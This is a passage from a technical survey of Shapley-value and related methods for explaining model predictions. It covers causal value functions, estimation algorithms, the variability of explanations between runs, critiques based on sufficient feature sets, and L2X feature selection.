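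A local explanation is usually meant to describe the model, and for that purpose Chen, Janizek and colleagues prefer the marginal average. This seems right as long as the combined inputs are reasonably realistic. When they aren't, the scores still describe the model, but may describe behaviour that will never affect anyone. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a middle way, using axioms that link the scores directly to both the model and the data distribution.

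### Causal value functions

Janzing and colleagues keep the program's inputs separate from the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, decline to do so. They use

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where "do", a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means that someone sets the features in S to these values instead of merely observing them. Any features that those in S affect in the real world then change as well.

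In the copied-feature example, the scores now depend on why the features match. If x1 causes x2, or something else causes both, setting x2 doesn't change x1, and the scores are (1/2, 0), as with the marginal average. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 makes x1 equal to 1, and the scores are (1/4, 1/4). Here x2 gets credit for an indirect effect through x1, which Heskes and colleagues report separately from direct effects.

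Heskes and colleagues tried this on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal scores also attributed part of each prediction to the season, and so distinguished a cool day in October from a mild one in December. They think causal scores are closer to how people explain events, but they didn't test this on people.

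*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) keeps the conditional average but counts only orders that put causes before effects. If x2 causes x1, only one order remains, so x2 gets the full 1/2 and x1, the only feature the model reads, gets nothing. Heskes and colleagues object that these scores can change abruptly. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is 1, each feature normally gets 1/4 for an output of 1. Declaring that the first feature causes the second, with an effect of zero strength, changes the scores to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

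Both approaches require causal knowledge that many users lack. Heskes and colleagues reduce this requirement to a rough causal order of the features and a judgement about whether features at the same level share a common cause or affect each other.

### What a report of Shapley scores should state

A score of 1/4 for x2 means little to a reader who doesn't know which value function produced it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature attributions and illustrate it with a credit model.

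| What to state | The credit example |
|---|---|
| The model and the output explained | Boosted decision trees; probability of default |
| What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display | The 14 columns of the table |
| The baseline or reference data | 1,000 samples of the training data |
| The value function | Marginal average |
| How the method covers the coalitions | An exact algorithm for trees |
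| Which axioms hold | Shapley's four, plus Lundberg and Lee's three properties |
| Approximation error and random seeds | No sampling over coalitions |
| Whether the scores change when the model's parameters are randomised | They do |
| A measure of fidelity or stability | An error of 0.012 when noise is added to the inputs |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

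The checklist is their proposal, not an agreed standard. Its third, fourth and last items matter most for the dispute over absent features. Given the correlation of 0.71, for instance, some of the combined inputs may be unrealistic, and conditional scores could look different. Readers would also need to know how a study estimated its conditional averages to interpret conditional scores, and which causal order it assumed to interpret causal scores, but the checklist has no separate item for either.

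## Estimating Shapley scores

Computing an exact Shapley score requires evaluating the value function v on every coalition of features, and d features have 2ᵈ coalitions. The 23 columns of the loan data give about 8.4 million coalitions, and 30 features give more than a billion. With the marginal average, each value of v is itself an average over background rows, the past inputs that supply values for the unknown features. With 100 background rows, an exact explanation of one loan decision would take about 840 million queries of the model. People therefore either use the structure of a particular kind of model or estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions.

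### When exact scores are feasible

No shortcut is likely to work for every model. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, computing the scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. Computing that average is intractable even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models a lender might use. The difficulty comes from the S-shaped function that turns a weighted sum into a probability. If we explain the weighted sum (the log-odds) instead, the simple formula for linear models gives the scores directly.

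Computing exact Shapley scores is harder when features are related. Van den Broeck and colleagues found it intractable even for trivial classifiers when the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which they are independent within each class. When the distribution consists of the rows of a dataset, the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Musco and Witter (2024) point out in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that even guaranteeing estimates within a fixed percentage of the true scores is intractable in general.

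These results concern the worst case, which some models have enough structure to avoid. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists fast exact algorithms for linear models, decision trees, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (2026) extends exact computation to ordinary neural networks on some datasets where it was previously infeasible.

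### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimate follows the definition of the Shapley value, but averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with no features known, add them in that order and compute v after each addition.
3. Credit each change in v to the feature just added.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits for each feature.

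The credits from each order add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value, so the estimates satisfy efficiency however few orders we use. They are also correct on average, but their typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*). In the four-row example, each order gives x1 a credit of either 1/4 or −1/4. The typical error in its score is 0.025 after 100 orders and 0.0125 after 400.

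### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together by fitting a linear model, much as LIME does. The linear model predicts v(S) as φ₀ plus the scores of the features in S. KernelSHAP chooses the scores to minimise

Σ w(|S|) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ]²,

where the outer sum runs over coalitions, the inner one over the features i in S, and the weight of a coalition of size s is

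w(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d,s) × s × (d − s)].

C(d,s) is the number of coalitions of size s. With four features, the weights for sizes 1, 2 and 3 are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The formula would divide by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit has to match their values exactly, which guarantees efficiency.

If the fit includes every coalition, it gives the exact Shapley values, a result that Fumagalli and colleagues trace to Charnes and others in 1988. In the four-row example, x1 alone adds 1/4 and x2 alone adds 1/2, but the scores must add up to 1/4, so the total is 1/2 too high. Because the two coalitions of size 1 have equal weights, the best fit subtracts 1/4 from each, which gives 0 and 1/4 as before.

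In practice, KernelSHAP fits the model to a sample of coalitions. This usually makes better use of each evaluation than permutation sampling, because every coalition helps determine every score. If the features don't interact, the estimates become exact once the sample has enough different coalitions to determine the fit.

In paired sampling, whenever the sample includes a coalition, it also includes the complement, which contains all the other features. Musco and Witter found that this cut the error by a factor of about four or more. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted sum of v(S) − v(Sᶜ) over the coalitions S that contain it, where Sᶜ is the complement of S. Paired sampling measures these differences directly, so anything v(S) and v(Sᶜ) have in common cancels out and can't add noise to the estimates.

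### TreeSHAP and FastSHAP

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed for decision trees, computes exact scores without enumerating the coalitions. A tree sends an input through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds the output. By additivity, we can treat each leaf as a separate game and add up the scores. The value of each game is the leaf's output m if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise.

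With a fixed baseline, the scores for one leaf have a simple formula. Let A be the features whose input values pass the tests on the way to the leaf while their baseline values fail, and let B be the features for which the reverse holds. Features that pass with both values score zero, and if any feature fails with both, the leaf contributes nothing to any score. Otherwise, the input reaches the leaf only when every feature in A is known and no feature in B is. In a random order, a feature in A therefore adds the leaf's value m to the prediction if the rest of A comes before it and all of B comes after it. If A has a features and B has b, each feature in A gets m(a − 1)!b!/(a + b)!, and each feature in B gets −m a!(b − 1)!/(a + b)!.

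The four-row model is a tree that tests x1 first and tests x2 only if x1 is 0. These are the scores for the input (1,1) with the baseline (0,0):

| Leaf | Output m | A | B | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 1 | x1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | −1/2 | none | x1, x2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | 3/2 | x2 | x1 | −3/4 | 3/4 |
| Total | | | | 1/2 | 1 |

The totals match the scores we computed from the coalitions for this baseline. Averaging the totals over many baselines gives the marginal scores. The computation time depends on the number of leaves and the depth of the trees, and no longer doubles with each added feature.

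Another version of TreeSHAP needs no baseline. When it reaches a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of the training data that went each way. This only roughly approximates the conditional average, so two settings of the same software can give different scores. Both versions require access to the trees, which a refused applicant doesn't have.

FastSHAP, by Jethani and colleagues, trains a neural network to output the scores directly. Each training step takes a past input and a random coalition, drawn with probabilities proportional to KernelSHAP's weights. It adds up the network's scores for the features in the coalition, compares the total with the actual change in v, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. A final correction spreads any shortfall equally over the features so that the scores satisfy efficiency. Training doesn't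 require true Shapley scores as examples, because those scores minimise the average error.

Once trained, the network estimates a new input's Shapley scores in one pass. Training it is worthwhile for a bank that explains thousands of decisions a day, but not for someone who wants to explain only one. Its estimates can also be wrong for an unusual applicant, and nobody would know without estimating that applicant's scores another way.

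### Better estimates from fewer calls

Most recent work tries to get more accurate scores from the same number of calls, where a call is one evaluation of v. With a fixed baseline, each call takes one query of the model.

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, changes how KernelSHAP samples coalitions. With 100 features, KernelSHAP is about 25 times as likely to draw a coalition of size 1 as one of size 50, whereas Leverage SHAP is equally likely to draw any size. It samples coalitions by their leverage, a measure of how much a data point can affect a regression. Musco and Witter proved that a coalition's leverage depends only on its size. Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had roughly half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP software. On crime statistics with 101 features, at ten calls per feature, the average squared error fell from 2.3% to 1.4% of the squared size of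 the scores.

Leverage SHAP also guarantees a fit close to the best possible one with a number of calls roughly proportional to d log d. However, the resulting bound on the error in the scores gets weaker as interactions between features get stronger, because a linear model then describes v less well.

Witter and colleagues fit a more flexible model, boosted decision trees, to the sampled coalitions to predict v. They compute the trees' Shapley scores exactly, then use sampling to estimate the scores of the difference between v and the trees' predictions. Because Shapley scores are additive, they can then add the two sets. At 40 calls per feature, this method, Tree MSR, had an average error 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With very few calls, the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP does better.

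These comparisons may overstate Tree MSR's accuracy. To know the true scores for datasets with 30 or more features, Witter and colleagues had to explain random forests, which are themselves made of trees. *Verified SHAP* provides a check with exact scores for neural networks. In that check, Leverage SHAP again beat KernelSHAP, but Tree MSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets.

Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, OddSHAP, fits only the part of v that affects the Shapley value, including the most important interactions. They compared estimators on eight tasks with 14 to 101 features, at about 100 calls per feature. These are the mean squared errors for the smallest and largest tasks:

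| Estimator | Text classifier, 14 features, 1,440 calls | Crime statistics, 101 features, 11,126 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.75 |
| Regression-adjusted | 0.000031 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.13 |

(The two columns have different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

All these methods decide how to sample before seeing any results. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses earlier results to choose each new pair of coalitions, picking the pair whose values should have the highest mutual information with the unknown scores. On tasks with 14 to 111 features, this gave the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 calls, and sometimes needed only about half as many calls as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. But choosing the coalitions for 8,192 calls takes about 15 minutes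 on the larger tasks. OddSHAP is therefore faster overall when a call takes 0.01 seconds, while ShapleyOG is faster when a call takes 0.1 seconds or more.

### Words in a prompt

A prompt to a language model can contain hundreds of words, and the meaning of one word often depends on others. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Neither word is praise by itself, and the scores don't show that the praise comes from combining them. Methods that score interactions have usually had to list every possible group of words, which has limited them to about 20 features.

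*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) scales this to about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It replaces some words with a neutral mask and records how the output changes. The output is a class score for a classifier and, for generated text, the probability the model assigns to its original answer given the masked input.

SPEX then describes v as a sum of terms, each belonging to a group of words. A term adds a fixed amount when an even number of its words are masked and subtracts the same amount when an odd number are. SPEX finds the few large terms using methods from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. It chooses the masks so that the pattern of changes in the output identifies the group of words responsible. The number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of words, so 1,000 words require about 50% more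 calls than 100.

The same terms give the Shapley scores. For a group with an even number of words, masking all of them has the same effect as masking none, so the group adds nothing to each word's score. For a group with an odd number, the difference between the two effects is split equally among the words.

On long inputs, SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly masked text up to 20% better than single-word scores did. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) observes that the annotators only listed the sentences, so matching their list doesn't confirm that the model combines those sentences in the way SPEX reports.

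SPEX still needs about 20,000 calls for 100 features, which is a lot of computation with a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls about tenfold. They noticed that when a group of words has a large interaction, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them on the masked outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. On inputs with about 60 to 512 features, it predicted masked outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per feature.

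The advantage is smaller for someone who wants only Shapley scores. Witter and colleagues report that ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP up to about five calls per feature, and less accurate beyond that. The tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX also mask about half the input on average, so they mostly measure how well an explanation predicts the model's response to broken text. These inputs are again unrealistic, and testing on them puts Shapley scores at a disadvantage, because KernelSHAP gives more weight to coalitions with nearly all or nearly none of the features.

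### How much repeated runs differ

If an estimate relies on random sampling, running the same software twice can give two different explanations of the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, separately from disagreement between different methods. It identifies three sources of randomness: training the model, choosing background rows and sampling coalitions.

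They used four datasets with 8 to 16 features: two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes. They trained five kinds of model on these datasets, from single decision trees to a transformer, a type of neural network. One random seed controlled the training and another controlled the choice of background rows, so they could vary one while holding the other fixed. Each explanation used 100 background rows, a common number in SHAP's tutorials, and KernelSHAP used at most 1,024 coalitions. They compared five runs for every input.

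The largest changes occurred on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. With the transformer fixed and only the explanation repeated, two runs produced different leading features for the same borrower 42.9% of the time. On the smaller credit dataset and the diabetes data, the feature that led on average also led in about 96% to 97% of runs.

Hwang and colleagues don't attribute all of this variation to the background rows, because their seeds didn't fully control how KernelSHAP sampled coalitions. But Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so 1,024 coalitions is the full set. The background rows are therefore the likely cause in that case, and sampling coalitions better wouldn't help.

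They open with a refused applicant, Alice, whose three most important features change completely between two runs. Her case is extreme, since the leading feature was usually stable in the smaller credit dataset it comes from. Still, a lender that gave her only one of the two lists would be giving advice that depended partly on chance.

The scores themselves changed very little between runs, and the distance between two runs' scores almost never exceeded the study's threshold for a large difference, even where the rankings changed. When several features have nearly equal scores, a small error can reorder them. A ranked list alone doesn't show whether the first feature is far ahead of the second or nearly tied with it.

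Explanations of confident predictions weren't always stable either. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, they sometimes varied more than explanations of uncertain ones. Retraining the model generally caused more of the variation on the two smaller datasets, while repeating the explanation caused more on the two larger ones.

Replacing the random background rows with 100 cluster centres made repeated runs agree much better, but it also changed the value function. On Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of these explanations differed substantially in their top three features from explanations that used all the training data. A method that chose more representative background rows gave explanations closer to the full-data ones, but the top feature for the transformer still differed between runs 32% of the time.

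Hwang and colleagues recommend running an explanation several times and reporting how much it varies. The random seeds on Sarpong and Commey's checklist only let someone else reproduce the same run. Using all the training data as background would remove one source of randomness, but for Give Me Some Credit it would take about 37 million model queries per borrower, compared with about 100,000 for a background of 100 rows.

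## Whether a Shapley score measures importance

Some Shapley scores are odd even when they are computed exactly, without sampling. In the four-row example, x1 guarantees the output at (1,1) but has an exact score of 0, and x2 scores 1/4 even though changing it alone leaves the output the same. Since 2023, the computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have argued in a series of papers that such scores mislead anyone who ranks features by them.

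### Sufficient sets and relevant features

Their argument starts from sufficient sets, which are sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. For numerical outputs, the prediction can be allowed to vary within a small tolerance. The full set of features is always sufficient, so the informative sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. Logicians call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. At (1,1), the only abductive explanation is {x1}.

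A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can alter the prediction when only they change. At (1,1) this is again {x1}. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, and the same features appear across both kinds. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one of these explanations, and irrelevant otherwise. So x1 is relevant but has a Shapley score of zero, and the whole attribution goes to x2, which is irrelevant.

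Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, looked for such mismatches in every non-constant function of four yes/no features. There are 65,534 of these functions, each with 16 inputs. The last column shows the paper's counts divided by the total number of predictions.

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
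| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise the percentages of functions, but these count a function even if only one of its 16 inputs shows the mismatch. The kind of mismatch in the four-row example affects about one prediction in 180. Most functions in the complete list look like random tables, unlike a model trained on loans, so neither column measures how often real explanations have this problem. Marques-Silva and Huang prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for any number of yes/no features.

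The problem can also occur in continuous models, which change smoothly like many real models instead of jumping from one value to another like these functions. Létoffé and colleagues constructed a continuous model with two features between 0 and 2. Its output is always 1 when x1 is 1, and the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. With the model's adjustable constant at 1/4, the average outputs match those in the four-row example, so the scores at (1,1) are again 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. (Létoffé and colleagues give 1/2 for x2, which is correct for a constant of 1/2.) They chose the model's coefficients to make x1's score exactly zero, so the example doesn't show that the problem is common.

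### Whether relevance is the right test

Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading if a relevant feature gets a score of zero or an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. Their argument therefore assumes that a feature matters exactly when it belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

Marques-Silva and Huang give three reasons for it: simpler explanations are better, a list of all the features would explain every prediction without minimality, and an irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction. The last reason holds only while the features in some sufficient set keep their values. If x1 changes to 0 in the four-row example, x2 determines whether the output rises to 3/2 or falls to −1/2, which someone thinking of changing x1 would want to know.

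Relevance also ignores the size of an effect. Suppose a lender's model adds up points for ten features, and one of them can change the total by only a hundredth of a point. Fixing all ten features is the only way to guarantee the exact total, so all ten are relevant. Allowing the total to vary slightly would exclude the trivial feature, but then the user's choice of tolerance would determine which features count as relevant.

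The premise is therefore more convincing about x1 than about x2. An account of importance is hard to defend if it gives none to x1, which guarantees the output. Giving x2 some credit is easier to defend, because x2 strongly affects the model on other inputs.

### What a score of zero means

Defenders of Shapley scores can reply that the scores answer a different question, which Kumar and colleagues phrase as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" In this example, the question is why the output is 1 rather than the average, 3/4.

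Learning that x1 = 1 can raise or lower the prediction, depending on the order in which we learn the features. It adds 1/4 if we learn it first and subtracts 1/4 if we learn it second. Each change has a weight of 1/2, so the contributions are +1/8 and −1/8. These cancel, giving x1 a score of zero even though it changes the prediction in both orders.

The score is correct in that sense, but people often claim more for it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whom Marques-Silva and Huang quote, wrote that their method's properties ensure that the scores reflect any effect a feature has on the output, but the score of x1 is a counterexample.

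*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) attributes surprising scores to how people set up the game, and splits that game into simpler ones with one reference input each. In the four-row example, these are the fixed-baseline games, in which x1 scored 1/2, −1/2, 0 and 0. Reporting all four scores would show that x1 matters, which their average of 0 hides.

### Regional explanations

Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging all of a feature's marginal contributions is a sensible summary, because people find some comparisons more meaningful than others. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) also traces the cancellation of positive and negative contributions to this averaging. They can cancel when v is the expected output for one input, because adding a feature can raise or lower v. If v instead measures how much of the output's variance a set of features explains, adding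 a feature never lowers it, so nothing can cancel.

Averaging over all subsets can also give credit to parts of the model that play no role in the prediction. Amoukou and Brunel consider a model that outputs x1 + x2 when x6 is negative or zero and x3 + x4 when x6 is positive. Suppose the features are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. For an input with a negative x6, the model uses only x1 and x2. But x3 comes before x6 in half of the orders, and at that point the model still has a one-half chance of using x3. The score of x3 is therefore a quarter of its value, and the score of x1 is three-quarters of its value. If x1 is 0.2 and x3 is 0.8, x3 gets a score of 0.2, which is higher than the 0.15 for x1, even though the model doesn't use x3.

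Their alternative, R-LOCO, measures how much worse the prediction for each row of data becomes without each feature. It then groups rows with similar results and gives each row its group's averages. In the four-row example, the natural groups are the rows with x1 = 0 and the rows with x1 = 1. With squared error, the explanation for (1,1) is then 5/16 for x1 and 0 for x2, which agrees with the sufficient sets.

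In tests on the x6 model, R-LOCO's highest-ranked features included 97% of those the model had used, compared with 41% for Shapley scores and 53% for LIME. With the weights of three-quarters and one-quarter above, exact Shapley scores should rank about 80% of the used features highest if x6 is left out of the ranking, so something besides the averaging must have contributed to the 41%.

R-LOCO fell to 67% on a model with interactions, and it depends on finding the right groups. Amoukou and Brunel give an example where it can't find them, using a model that outputs x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when x1 is negative. Leaving out either feature causes the same squared error in both cases, so R-LOCO can't tell the two cases apart unless it also records the direction of the error.

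### A game based on sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley value but replace the value function with one where v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. They take the idea from measures of voting power, in which a voter gets credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one. In the four-row example, v is 1 for {x1} and {x1, x2} and 0 for the other sets. Adding x1 always makes the set sufficient and adding x2 never does, so the corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

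With this game, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. This removes the mismatches, but only because Létoffé and colleagues defined misleading scores in terms of relevance. The corrected scores also work for outputs with no numerical order, such as "cat" and "dog". But they are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. In the model that adds up points for ten features, each feature would get 1/10.

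*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) instead builds scores from the minimal sufficient sets alone. It rules out the Shapley value for this purpose because computing a Shapley value also requires the values of other sets.

Checking sufficiency on every possible input is too slow for complex models. In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) present nuSHAP, a program that checks a sample of inputs instead. It counts a set of features as sufficient if no sampled input with the same values for those features has a different output. They say nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead, but the guarantee applies only to the sample. In the copied-feature example, if the sample contains only real data, x2, which the model doesn't use, looks sufficient by itself, and each feature gets a score of 1/2.

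Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using the same samples for both. They explained 50 predictions per dataset, or 20 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. To measure overlap, they took the share of features that two rankings have in common in the top one, top two and so on up to the top five, and weighted these shares by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The last column shows the overlap expected from two random rankings, calculated from those weights.

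| Dataset | Features | Model | Mean overlap, SHAP ranked by score | Mean overlap, SHAP ranked by size of score | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14 | Logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| corral | 6 | Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| iris | 4 | Decision tree | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | Decision tree | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| connect_4 | 42 | Nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
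| spambase | 57 | Nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| spectf | 44 | Nearest neighbours | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | 166 | Boosted trees | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | 85 | Boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| dna | 180 | Boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 784 | Neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two. This conclusion fits MNIST and perhaps coil2000, but not the rest of the table. The overlap is high for iris and mux6, even considering how few features they have, and it is well above chance for spambase and dna.

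The overlap can never reach 1, because the five weights add up to only 0.97. Iris has just four features, which limits its overlap to 0.94. They are also surprised that no overlap reaches 1, but the highest they report equal these limits, 0.97 for corral and mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so the two rankings appear to have matched completely for some inputs.

The rankings still differ substantially on most of the larger datasets. Part of the reason may be that the samples covered very little of the possible inputs, so a set could pass as sufficient only because no sampled input contradicted it. The two programs also measure different things, so disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. This study didn't test which ranking is more helpful, which would require giving both to people with a task to do.

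### Predicting what a change would do

A refused applicant may want to know whether raising a feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues show how a Shapley score can mislead them. Their model has one feature, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs 2 − (x − 1)². At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature scores 2. Someone might take this large positive score as a reason to increase x, but the output is already at its maximum and any change would lower it.

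*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Suppose two models use only income. Both output 10 at the applicant's income and 5 at the baseline, so income scores 5 in both. But near the applicant's income, one model's output could rise with income while the other's falls. The score depends only on the outputs at those two points, so it doesn't measure the slope at either.

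Their theorem covers attributions that are linear and complete, which is another name for efficiency. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's rate of change along a path from a baseline to the input. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

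- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour under consideration near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks usually are.

Under these conditions, for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. A test that uses only the scores therefore can't reliably tell whether the output is rising or falling, or whether a feature affects it. If the test correctly reports a rise at least 70% of the time for every model whose output is rising, it also wrongly reports a rise at least 70% of the time for some models whose output is falling. Guessing "rising" 70% of the time without looking at the scores would do just as well.

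This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the model's rate of change at the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

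In the test about raising a feature, a higher score is taken as a sign that the output would rise. This assumption fails even for a linear model, where a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative score whenever its value is below average, so near-random results were to be expected. The results are still evidence against a common way of reading the scores, but a reader who took the average into account could do better on a nearly linear model.

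We can still answer some questions about how changing a feature affects the prediction. In a linear model, we can calculate the coefficients from the scores and each feature's value and average. If the model is smooth at a point, the gradient there reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change to one feature. The theorem doesn't cover the corrected scores, because they don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If we check sufficiency on the whole model, changing only a feature whose corrected score is zero never changes the prediction.

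For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. In the four-row example, two queries are enough. Changing x2 gives (1,0), where the output is still 1, and changing x1 gives (0,1), where it rises to 3/2. For a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect an effect on the output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, so this approach would be infeasible for a whole image.

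## The most informative subset of features, and how it can leak the answer

Instance-wise feature selection explains a prediction by choosing the k features of that input that are most informative about the model's output. If a model labels a film review, the explanation might be ten words from the review, without scores. Unlike a sufficient set, these words don't have to guarantee the label, only leave less uncertainty about it than any other ten words from the review would.

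### L2X

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach and a method called L2X. The aim is to choose the subset of features S that maximises the mutual information I(X_S; Y) between the values of those features, X_S, and the model's output, Y.

To get from this average over all inputs to a single prediction, Chen, Song and colleagues prove a theorem. It states that the best choice for each input x is the set S that minimises

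E[log₂ 1/p(Y | x_S)].

Here p(Y | x_S) is the probability of the output given the chosen values, and E averages over the outputs the model might give for x. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome with probability p, so likely outcomes get short messages. The quantity is therefore the average length of a message that tells the model's output to someone who knows only the chosen features. The best features make this average shortest.

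In the four-row example, the output at (1,1) is 1. Knowing that x1 is 1 determines the output, so the message needs 0 bits. Knowing only that x2 is 1 leaves two equally likely outputs, 1 and 3/2, so the message needs 1 bit. With k = 1, the best choice is therefore x1. This reverses the Shapley ranking, in which x1 scored 0 and x2 scored 1/4, because Shapley scores measure how far each feature moves the average output, whereas the message length depends only on how much uncertainty remains.

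For a real model, nobody can compute p(Y | x_S) for every possible set. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose ten words from a text of 400. L2X instead trains a network, the predictor, to guess the black box's output from the chosen features, with all the others set to zero. If q is the predictor's probability, then

E[log q(Y | X_S)] ≤ E[log p(Y | X_S)],

and the two sides are equal only if q matches p. In terms of messages, a code based on the wrong probabilities makes messages longer on average. The left-hand side, plus the entropy of Y, is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. L2X raises this bound by training the predictor together with another network, the selector, which chooses the features.

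Choosing features causes a further difficulty. Networks learn through small adjustments, but a feature is either in the set or out of it, so a small adjustment to the selector usually changes nothing. L2X blurs the choice during training:

1. The selector gives each feature i a score wᵢ.
2. Random noise Gᵢ shifts each score, and feature i gets the weight exp((wᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all features. Chen, Song and colleagues set τ to 0.1, which is low enough for one feature to get nearly all the weight most of the time.
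3. After k such draws, each feature keeps the largest weight it received.
4. The predictor receives the features multiplied by their weights, and both networks adjust to improve its guess.

Once trained, the selector scores all the features of a new input in a single pass, and L2X shows the k highest-scoring ones. As with FastSHAP, the training is worthwhile only if there are many predictions to explain.

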